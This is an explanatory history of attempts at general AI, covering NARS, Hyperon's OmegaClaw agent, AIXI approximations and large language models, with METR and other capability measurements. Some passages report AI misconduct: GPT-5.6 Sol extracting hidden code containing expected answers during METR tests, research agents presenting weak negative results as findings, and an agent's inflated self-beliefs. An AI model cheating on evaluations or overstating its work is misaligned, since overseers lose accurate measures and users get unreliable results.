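- frequency = 1 × 0.75 = 0.75
- confidence = 1 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.54

The confidence formula multiplies the two frequencies and the two confidences together. A confidence of 0.54 corresponds to an evidence weight of *w* = 0.54/0.46, or about 1.17, so the conclusion has roughly as much support as one observed robin would give it. Confidence falls at each step, so the system hardly relies on the conclusion of a long chain of such deductions.

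NARS can also reason from the particular to the general. Given that robins are birds and that robins have red breasts, each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, it infers by induction that birds have red breasts. The conclusion also has frequency 1, taken directly from the premise about red breasts. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) notes that this rule differs drastically from anything in Bayesian statistics. A statistician would first ask what share of birds are robins. NARS doesn't use such figures because a system with little knowledge often lacks them and would have to make them up.

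NARS guards against silly generalisations by giving them low confidence. The induction about red breasts counts as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 units of evidence, less than one observation, so its confidence is 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45. If NARS then observes nine birds without red breasts, it adds the evidence together, and the frequency drops from 1 to 0.81/9.81, or about 0.08.

Goertzel's group developed a rival logic, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which uses background probabilities such as the share of birds that are robins. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* reports that the two logics often give similar results for strength multiplied by confidence when those probabilities are highly uncertain. Wang's choice to leave them out therefore seems to do little harm when the system knows little. It does more harm in a field like medicine, where people often know how common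 a disease is and a reasoner ought to use the figure.

NARS also avoids part of the problem with MYCIN's certainty factors. It records which inputs each belief rests on, and adds up the evidence for two beliefs only if those records don't overlap. This keeps it from counting an input twice when that input arrives by two chains of inference. NARS doesn't solve the problem of the Chernobyl reports, since three news stories from one source still arrive as three inputs.

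### Reasoning without enough time

*A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021) says that Wang's assumption requires the program to work in real time, accept new input at any moment, and run with constant processing power and storage. NARS therefore ranks its questions and beliefs by priority, works mostly on the high-ranking ones, and deletes others when memory fills up. It can give the best answer found so far and replace it later.

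Planners deal with the combinatorial explosion by using better search methods, whereas NARS is designed on the assumption that it will not finish searching. As a result, it may miss a conclusion that its own beliefs imply because it was processing something else.

### What running versions of NARS have done

Two implementations of NARS are OpenNARS and the newer OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), which Patrick Hammer and Tony Lofthouse presented in 2020. The 2021 work on the metamodel applied OpenNARS to a visual reasoning task in real time, and its researchers believed they were the first to do this. The larger framework around OpenNARS also represented knowledge graphs as lists of numbers for machine-learning programs to use. Success in such a framework shows that NARS can work alongside neural components, but it is hard to tell how much the reasoner contributed.

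*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) presents a more recent test set of reasoning problems in ordinary language, with translations into Narsese, the formal input language of NARS. ONA runs each translation, and fixed thresholds turn the resulting frequency into one of three labels. The test set can't show how often ONA reasons correctly, because the researchers kept a problem only if ONA's label matched the correct answer.

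Because of this filter, ONA gets every problem in the set right, so its score doesn't measure how often it would be right on a fresh set. The discarded problems would be more informative, since they are the ones where either the translation or the reasoner failed. The filter can also let through some bad translations, because with only three labels a wrong translation will sometimes produce the right label. It is still reasonable for its purpose, which was to produce a clean set of examples for testing translators.

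Getting tasks into NARS is a serious obstacle. The statement that robins are birds looks like this in Narsese:

```
<robin --> bird>. %1.00;0.90%
```

One such line is readable enough, but Narsese also has to express time, causes, plans and goals. *DriftScript* (2026), which proposes an easier language for programming NARS, reports that Narsese is hard to read and write, and that this has limited its use outside a community of specialists. Earlier implementations improved the reasoning engine but did not change the input language.

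In theory, NARS does well on breadth, since one logic covers classification, prediction and planning. It also comes closer than Cyc to learning without a programmer, because it changes its beliefs with experience and was designed to do so continuously. But a person or another program still has to translate each new subject into Narsese. Planners have the same difficulty with PDDL, as Cyc did with English. The vision project and the filtered test set are weak evidence of competence.

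Wang's answer to complaints about NARS's scores rests on his definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. By that definition, a specialised program that beats NARS at some task needn't be more intelligent. This is a fair point about what to measure, and it suggests a better test than a single score. If NARS adapts well, its performance on unfamiliar tasks should improve faster with experience than that of other learning systems given the same input.

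### Facts and programs in one graph

Goertzel has been trying to build general intelligence for over thirty years. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, by Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023), he recalls finding the idea of encoding all human knowledge by hand "absurd". In the early 1990s he wrote programs that were meant to organise themselves by recognising patterns, but they led to no practical applications, and he couldn't tell whether they were too small or wrong in principle. A company project called Webmind followed in the late 1990s. Goertzel blames the infrastructure of the time for its failure to produce practical AGI. The Novamente Cognition Engine came next, then OpenCog, and now Hyperon, a nearly complete rewrite of OpenCog.

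Hyperon stores its contents in a graph called the Atomspace. A language called MeTTa searches the graph and rewrites expressions in it. The question about Dallas from McCarthy's kind of knowledge base could look like this:

```
(in Dallas Texas)
(capital Texas Austin)
(= (capital-for $c)
   (match &self (, (in $c $s) (capital $s $k)) $k))
!(capital-for Dallas)
```

The first two lines are facts. The next two are a rule, with `$` marking variables and `&self` meaning the current graph. The exclamation mark tells the program to evaluate the last line, which it does in a few steps:

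1. It looks for a rule whose left side fits `(capital-for Dallas)` and finds one, with `$c` standing for Dallas.
2. It replaces the question with the rule's right side, which is a search for two facts that share a value of `$s`.
3. The two facts match as they did for McCarthy's inference engine, and the value of `$k`, Austin, replaces the search.

The rule is stored in the same graph as the facts, so a MeTTa program can search for it, remove it or add a better one with the same commands it uses on facts about Texas. The designers want a system that improves itself, so it must be able to inspect and change its own programs.

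Older AI languages such as Lisp and Prolog also let programs modify programs, and Lenat's EURISKO wrote its own heuristics. But a system that can change its rules still needs a way to find changes that help. Hyperon's designers hope to find them by running many methods, including logical inference, evolutionary program search, and neural networks, on one graph. The main open question about the design is whether these methods will help one another.

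### OmegaClaw and the agent called Max

Hyperon has produced software that people can download, the most accessible being OmegaClaw, a program for running AI agents. Shapira links to its public code in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Its control loop is only about 200 lines of MeTTa, according to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide on the website of the company Fetch.ai. A large language model reads messages, picks skills, and can pass a reasoning problem to one of two engines, one using PLN and the other using the logic of NARS. Patrick Hammer, who had worked on ONA, wrote most of the first version.

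The best-known demonstration involves Max Botnick, an OmegaClaw agent. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes giving Max a 30-page mathematical paper he had produced in about an hour with several language models, on when honesty benefits an intelligent system. Max objected that one theorem assumed an agent could detect its own dishonesty. It cited an earlier check in which five of its seven beliefs about itself were found to be inflated, and only a colleague's challenge had exposed this. Goertzel agreed and added a section requiring scheduled checks across the agent's separate stores of belief. Max then matched the paper's new terms to parts of its own code.

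Goertzel thinks this is a sign of real self-reflection, and the objection was a good one. But the transcript gives reasons for caution. In one message Max credits the colleague's challenge with exposing the five inflated beliefs, and in another it says the colleague caught two of the seven. These figures don't obviously agree, and Goertzel takes the second as an empirical measurement. The post's subtitle also says that Max "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly", but Max's last message on the subject describes the new checks as "validated but dormant" and not yet part of its running loop.

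It is also unclear what Hyperon contributed. Current language models can find a weak assumption in a mathematical argument without a symbolic engine, and a long-term memory in plain text would have been enough to recall the earlier incident. Goertzel describes Max as ordinary language models with a "thin but real" layer of Hyperon on top, and writes that it is "totally not human-level AGI yet". He also reports that these agents feel different from ordinary chatbots, which may be true but is a subjective impression.

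*Architectural Comparison*, a draft research plan, proposes to separate the effects of the continuous loop with its memory, the symbolic tools, the language model, and the wording of the prompts. Candidate measures include how long an agent keeps to a goal it has chosen, how often it corrects its own errors without being asked, and whether it uses the symbolic tools spontaneously. An experiment of this kind, with the symbolic tools switched off in half of the runs, would provide better evidence than any number of conversations with Max.

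OmegaClaw is also in tension with the 2023 overview, in which Goertzel and colleagues predicted that human-level AGI could not come from "current LLMs or anything centered on these". The system they have now released is centred on a language model. Its developers would answer that this is an early stage and that the symbolic part will grow.

### The plan for the rest of Hyperon

The full design, called PRIMUS, combines about a dozen mechanisms, including probabilistic logic, attention control, evolutionary program learning and the transfer of skills between subjects. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, written shortly after the AGI-26 conference, Goertzel proposes that groups of OmegaClaw agents read his research papers and add the mechanisms one at a time. The agents would compare each new version with the previous one under matched conditions and keep the mechanism only if it helped.

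The team cannot yet make the comparison because, as Goertzel noted when planning the work, "we don't yet actually have that battery of cognitive tasks". His proposed battery has ten environments, including a maze, a robot garden, a virtual science laboratory and a place for repairing software. To check the tests, the team would train specialised programs on each one and include traps to catch agents that memorise answers. He calls the whole scheme a hypothesis that remains to be demonstrated.

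Goertzel argues that any worthwhile mechanism in a design like this one should improve some measurable ability when added by itself, even if it makes others slightly worse. If he is right, the project can be tested at each step, and it can fail. He thinks intelligence may also jump suddenly once all the parts are working together, but he doesn't use that possibility to dismiss tests of single parts, as defenders of unfinished designs often do.

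He also lists results that should not count as progress, including "One impressive demonstration or one narrow benchmark win", which rules out the exchange with Max. Hyperon has released software, so it is more than a design. An OmegaClaw agent can attempt a wide range of tasks and take instructions in English, but a language model can do that by itself. The accounts of OmegaClaw's abilities come from people who are building the system or connecting products to it, and they don't show that the symbolic part passes any of the four tests. In his interview with Shapira, Goertzel gives 2029 as his date for AGI.

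### AIXI: an ideal agent in one equation

Hutter took the opposite approach to Goertzel. In 2000 he defined what a perfectly general agent would do with unlimited computing power, and left the question of how to build one for later. The result, AIXI, is formal but not logic-based in the way Cyc is, because it contains no statements of fact or rules of inference, only a rule for choosing actions. It belongs in this history because people have often used it as a model when forecasting how advanced AI will behave.

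In each cycle, an AIXI agent takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*. It doesn't know how its environment works, but it assumes that some computer program produces the observations and rewards. It considers every program *q* that would have produced its whole history so far, and gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simpler explanations count for more.

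For any possible future up to *m* cycles ahead, let *W* be the total weight of the programs that produce both the actual past and that future:

*W* = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), over all *q* with *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₜ₊ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₜ₊ₘ*r*ₜ₊ₘ

Here *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The action AIXI takes at time *t* is then:

*a*ₜ = argmax over *a*ₜ of Σ over *o*ₜ*r*ₜ … max over *a*ₜ₊ₘ of Σ over *o*ₜ₊ₘ*r*ₜ₊ₘ of (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₜ₊ₘ) × *W*

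The agent adds up the reward in each possible future, weights it by how simply programs can explain that future, and picks the action with the highest weighted total. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent expects to choose well at later steps too, using what it will have learned by then.

For example, suppose an agent has a left and a right button, and only two programs fit its history. In both programs, pressing left gives a reward of 1. Pressing right gives 0 in program A, which is 10 bits long, and 3 in program B, which is 12 bits long. A is two bits shorter, so it has four times the weight, or 80% against 20%. With one move remaining, the agent presses left, because left is certain to give 1 and right gives an average of only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. With ten moves remaining, pressing left every time gives 10. Pressing right once reveals which program is true, after which the agent can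 choose the better button. It gets a total of 9 if A is true and 30 if B is true, for an average of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2, so it presses right. Exploration follows from the formula when enough moves remain to benefit from it, so curiosity doesn't have to be added separately.

The theory also limits AIXI's total prediction error. If the shortest program for the environment has *K* bits, the expected sum of the squared errors in AIXI's predicted probabilities is at most *K* × ln 2, however long the agent runs. For a 1,000-bit environment, the limit is about 693. The result covers predictions for the actions the agent actually takes, so it doesn't by itself guarantee that the agent will try the actions it could learn most from. *K* also depends on the choice of *U*.

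### Why nobody can run it

*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (Rathi, 2022) gives two reasons why no computer can calculate AIXI's choice. The first is that there are infinitely many programs to consider. The second is that some programs run forever without producing an output, and no general method can identify all of these programs in advance.

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to a length *l* and stops each one after a time *t*. The computing time for each action is about *t* × 2^*l*. With a limit of 100 bits, or about a dozen typed characters, there are more than 10³⁰ possible programs, and a machine testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. In 2019 Susumu Katayama proposed another version, UCAI, which uses a programming language in which every program finishes. It goes through the possible environments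 in a stream that can be cut off at any point. Rathi concludes that UCAI has the same problem, since any stream long enough to describe a person's surroundings would take far too long to process.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2009) describes an agent, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, that gives up much more of AIXI's generality in order to run on an ordinary workstation. It replaces both computationally demanding parts of AIXI's formula.

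For prediction, it replaces the set of all programs with a set of prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of input from the last few bits. For example, if a 1 has followed the bits 01 three times out of four, the tree predicts another 1 with probability (3 + ½)/(4 + 1) = 0.7. Trees can look back different distances, and simpler trees get more weight, as simpler programs do in AIXI. The number of trees is astronomical, but context tree weighting (the CTW in the name) calculates their combined prediction exactly, with work that grows only in proportion to the maximum depth.

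The agent chooses actions using Monte Carlo tree search. Rather than examine every possible future, it simulates hundreds or thousands of them, drawing each observation at random from its own predictions. It simulates actions that have done well so far more often. With enough simulations, its estimates of each action's value approach those that a full calculation with the same predictions would give.

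### Nine small games

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine games without telling it the rules. It received only observations and rewards, encoded as strings of bits. In the Tiger game, for instance, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Listening gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the door with the gold gives 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. After listening once, opening the door that seems safe gives −6.5 on average. If two listens agree, that door has the gold with 97% probability, and opening it gives 6.7 on average. To play well, the agent had to learn from experience to listen again before opening a door.

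The results below are for the eight games with near-optimal play. A cycle is one action with the observation and reward that follow.

| Game | Cycles of experience | Search time per action | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four identical-looking cells | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger (the agent must also stand up first) | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
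| 4 × 4 grid, with no useful observations | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker, a game with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

Two of the scores are easy to compare with the best possible score. In Kuhn poker, a player in the agent's position can average at most 1/18, or about 0.056, against a perfect opponent, which rounds to the agent's score. A win at tic-tac-toe gives a reward of 2 and takes at least three moves, so no player could average more than 0.67 per move.

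The agent matched or beat two other general learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever the experimenters could compare them. It learned slowly by human standards, needing half a million moves for tic-tac-toe and five million for a game played with three cards. The games required little planning. When the experimenters replaced the tree search with a much cruder method, the scores barely changed, except in Extended Tiger, where the average fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

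The ninth game was a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent could see only nearby walls and whatever lay in a straight line from it. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

MC-AIXI-CTW is better at learning without a programmer than any other symbolic system so far. It learned the rules of tic-tac-toe by playing, whereas Cyc's staff would have written them down and a planner would have needed them in PDDL. People still had to encode each game in bits, decide what to reward, and adjust settings such as how many bits to look back. The agent also learned a separate model for each of the nine games, much as Soar's programmers wrote a separate agent for each job, so its breadth is more limited than the number of games suggests.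 It was competent at small games, and outsiders could check it because Veness and colleagues published the code.

The agent's main limitation comes from its use of suffix trees. It looked back at most 96 bits in these experiments, while a small photograph of 100 by 100 pixels in 256 shades of grey takes 80,000 bits. Veness and colleagues write that it would be "unrealistic" to expect their agent to handle real images or sound. They also had to make it try random actions during training, because looking far enough ahead to explore usefully without them, as in the two-button example, would have taken too much computing.

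They treat AIXI as a standard for ideal behaviour rather than an algorithm, and did not regard any of this as refuting it. They were optimistic about scaling the agent up, and suggested spreading the search over more processors and letting the agent learn which moves to try first. They also proposed replacing the last few bits with a list of yes-or-no questions about the agent's history, which could include statements in logic. A person or another program would have to choose the questions.

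## Large language models

The AIXI approximation learned by predicting the next bit of its input from at most the previous 96 bits. Large language models also learn by predicting what comes next, but they predict text and can take in hundreds of thousands of words at a time. One trained network can summarise a contract, repair a program and explain a joke. Neural network research took about sixty years to get that far, and for nearly all of that time it had produced no more of a general system than the symbolic tradition had.

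### Sixty years of narrow networks

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, described the perceptron in 1958. In its simplest form it is a single neuron that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. When it wrongly outputs 0, it adds the inputs to the weights, and when it wrongly outputs 1, it subtracts them. The threshold changes in a similar way. If any combination of weights and threshold gives the right answers, this procedure will find one.

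Often no such setting exists. Seymour Papert and McCarthy's old colleague Marvin Minsky worked out the limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). For example, a perceptron with two inputs cannot output 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, then with both inputs off the total is 0, which must not exceed *t*, so *t* ≥ 0. Each input alone must exceed the threshold, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*. But then *a* + *b* > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so the perceptron also outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

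An extra layer of neurons between input and output solves this problem, but Rosenblatt's procedure couldn't train one because it adjusts only the weights leading directly to the output. Minsky and Papert suspected that studying networks with more layers would be unproductive too. Interest in neural networks fell in the following years, though people still disagree about how much Minsky and Papert's book contributed.

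Backpropagation made it practical to train the inner layers. Several people had worked out the mathematics earlier, but Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made it popular in 1986. The method uses the chain rule from calculus to find how a slight increase in each weight would change the error, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In a network with one neuron in each layer, where *h* = *wx*, *y* = *vh* and the error is (*y* − target)², the error changes with *w* at a rate of 2(*y* − target) × *v* × *x*. If *x* = 1, *w* = 0.5, *v* = 2 and the target is 2, then *y* = 1 and the rate is −4. The rate is negative, so raising *w* reduces the error. With *v* held fixed, a step size of 0.01 takes *w* to 0.54 and *y* to 1.08.

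By the 1990s banks were reading cheques with networks that Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs had trained by backpropagation. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a network in a contest to label photographs with one of 1,000 categories. The right label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) observe that people usually tell the history of AI as a long preamble to a revolution that began around then. They suspect the more interesting question is whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget". The 2012 result looks mostly like a change in budget, since the network was also trained by backpropagation, but with 1.2 million labelled photographs, two graphics processors and a few newer techniques.

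The network was also narrow, because it could only label photographs. The Go program that beat a world champion in 2016 was narrow too, and couldn't label photographs. Neural networks still performed much like chess programs on the four tests.

### Training a network to predict text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. The training error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. If "Austin" comes after "The capital of Texas is" and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the error is 1.39. At 0.5, it would be 0.69. Training uses backpropagation to adjust the model's weights and reduce this error, over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it.

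Nearly all of today's large language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. At each layer, the network calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and brings in information from the relevant ones. In "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, the network can use information from "Dallas" directly when it processes "is", and it could do the same if many more words separated the two.

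Text contains traces of many different tasks, so predicting it well requires many abilities. A model has to translate to predict the next line of a French-English glossary well, and it has to add to predict the last digits of a column of sums. This is probably why one training method produces so many abilities, although developers can't use this to predict which abilities will appear or how good they will be.

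### What GPT-3 could do with a few examples

Before 2020, developers usually took a network that had learned to predict text and trained a separate copy for each job, with thousands of labelled examples. This was much like writing a separate Soar agent for each job. OpenAI's GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had 175 billion weights and did many jobs without this retraining. A user wrote a few examples in the prompt (the text given to the model), and GPT-3 continued the pattern. It got 77% of two-digit additions right with no examples and all of them right with 50. With 50 examples, it also got about 80% of three-digit additions right, but fewer than 10% of five-digit ones.

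GPT-3 was not very competent, even at arithmetic that a pocket calculator does perfectly. It mattered because anyone who could type could give it a new task in ordinary English. McCarthy had wanted something similar from his advice taker. A planner needs a PDDL file, Cyc needed CycL, and NARS needs Narsese, so a specialist had to encode each new subject.

A few examples seem sometimes to teach the model a new task and sometimes only to indicate which familiar task the user wants. Brown and colleagues invented words, such as "farduddle" for jumping up and down very fast, and GPT-3 used them sensibly in new sentences, although no training text can have taught it their meaning. The planning tests with random names are later evidence that models can learn something new from examples. Whether or not the task is new, the examples don't change the weights, so they don't carry over to the next conversation.

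### Instructions and checkable answers

A network trained only on prediction isn't a very good assistant. If someone asks it a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) dealt with this in three stages:

1. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model trained on predicting those answers.
2. People ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A second network learned from the rankings to give each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))). A lead of one point means that people would choose A about 73% of the time.
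3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model to produce answers with higher scores.

OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many weights.

Developers later applied reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a program can check. The model might write eight attempts at a mathematics problem, each with its reasoning, and get two of them right. Training then makes the steps in the two successful attempts more probable and those in the other six less probable. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that this training alone raised one of its models' scores from 15.6% to 71% on a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. No one writes the reasoning steps into the model, but it learns to try an approach, detect a mistake and go back.

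This works best where success is easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, credits it with gains in coding and mathematics but notes that it is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction. Almost all the evidence on what the models can do shows the same unevenness.

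### How long a task they can do

Language models have far more users outside the organizations that build them than any symbolic system had. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. That fairly easily establishes breadth and outside use, but competence needs separate evidence because a product can be popular without working well.

Language models have improved very quickly at mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. The best model scored about 5% when the research group Epoch AI launched the test in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and that Epoch had declared the test saturated. More recently, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and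 Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. This is one commentator's brief account of a joint effort, so it is weak evidence of what Claude could have done alone.

For other kinds of work, the most influential measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure:

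1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools for running programs.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

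In August 2025, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra (2026) explains why in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, using the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 as an example. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them, and the best models were solving nearly everything. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

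METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

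Cheating can also distort measurements of a model's abilities. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, which doesn't show that it could do the task METR meant to measure. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

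### Fifty per cent, eighty per cent and the office

A model that succeeds half the time is often not much use without someone to check its work. Marcus makes this objection to METR's graph in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, though he accepts that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, is a real advance. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

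If its 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, a curve of METR's type through both points gives a success rate of 1/(1 + *t*/16) for a task of *t* hours. The rate is 94% for a one-hour task and reaches 99% only for tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar pace to the others.

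METR's tasks are also better defined than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. They are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people who set the times knew little about the particular project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar growth but very different absolute horizons.

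Records from inside AI companies cover tasks closer to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents (models that act through tools) completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models efficiently. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks complete can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct.

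Naam calculates from such data that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR-style extrapolations for current models give times 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap was predictable, because METR knew that experts on a project could be up to ten times as fast as its testers. Naam's comparison also relies on converting a general capability score into a time horizon, and he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks. Even if he is off by a factor of three, the time horizons on METR's graph are a poor guide to what an agent can do unsupervised in an office.

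Scores also depend on how a test is graded. Tests of computer use often check only whether the final result is right, so an agent that fills in a form perfectly but forgets to save it scores zero. If an agent performs each of 20 steps correctly 98% of the time and never repairs a mistake, it will finish the whole task only 67% of the time. If each correct step earned equal credit, the same agent would score about 98% on average. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can finish the task much more than 67% of the time.

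*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on long, difficult professional tasks in 11 fields, and the best model scored 12%. According to Tamindir's Turkish news report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, the best model was Claude Opus 5.5, each task had an eight-hour limit, and every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores in biology and cybersecurity, so those scores understate the models' ability. Companies that sell training data to AI developers wrote the tasks, and they have an interest in finding weaknesses.

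Developers report better results for their own models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. The article cites OpenAI's claim that the model answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. Requiring five correct answers is a sensible measure of reliability. If every question were equally hard, a model would need to be right about 91% of the time to reach that score.

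### Two research papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that no program can check, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished AI papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

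The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. Both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and made no major changes of direction after that, although both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. They asked other AI systems dozens of times to review their drafts. Those systems found many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

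Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but they hadn't yet tried the stronger models released since.

Newer evidence fits the same pattern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published in November, on longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Zvi complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, though this is one reviewer's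 impression.

### Is it general intelligence?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived, citing the range of subjects, tasks and languages that one model could handle and its ability to follow new instructions. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but still general-purpose. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a narrower claim at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as saying that people may one day date the creation of AGI to around the time of the launch, and that "it might be about this model". Astra, in its best setup, had solved nearly all of ARC Prize's puzzles, but ARC Prize replied that success on its test doesn't prove general intelligence.

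LeCun, who trained the cheque-reading networks, has argued for years that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, partly because their errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of introducing an error the model can't recover from, only 37% of 100-token answers will be right, and almost no much longer ones. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that models can't recover from errors now looks wrong. Models trained by reinforcement learning often notice and correct their mistakes, and they can write long, valid mathematical arguments.

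LeCun's argument about the physical world has held up better. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, roughly fifty times as much as the text used to train a large model at the time, and infers that text alone can't teach a system how the world behaves. Critics reply that most of what the eyes receive is repetitive, and that people born blind grow up as intelligent as anyone else. Neither point settles the matter, nor do scores on software and mathematics tests, which don't involve handling objects. Even if LeCun is right about language models, that doesn't support logic-based approaches, because his proposed alternative is another kind of neural network that learns from video.

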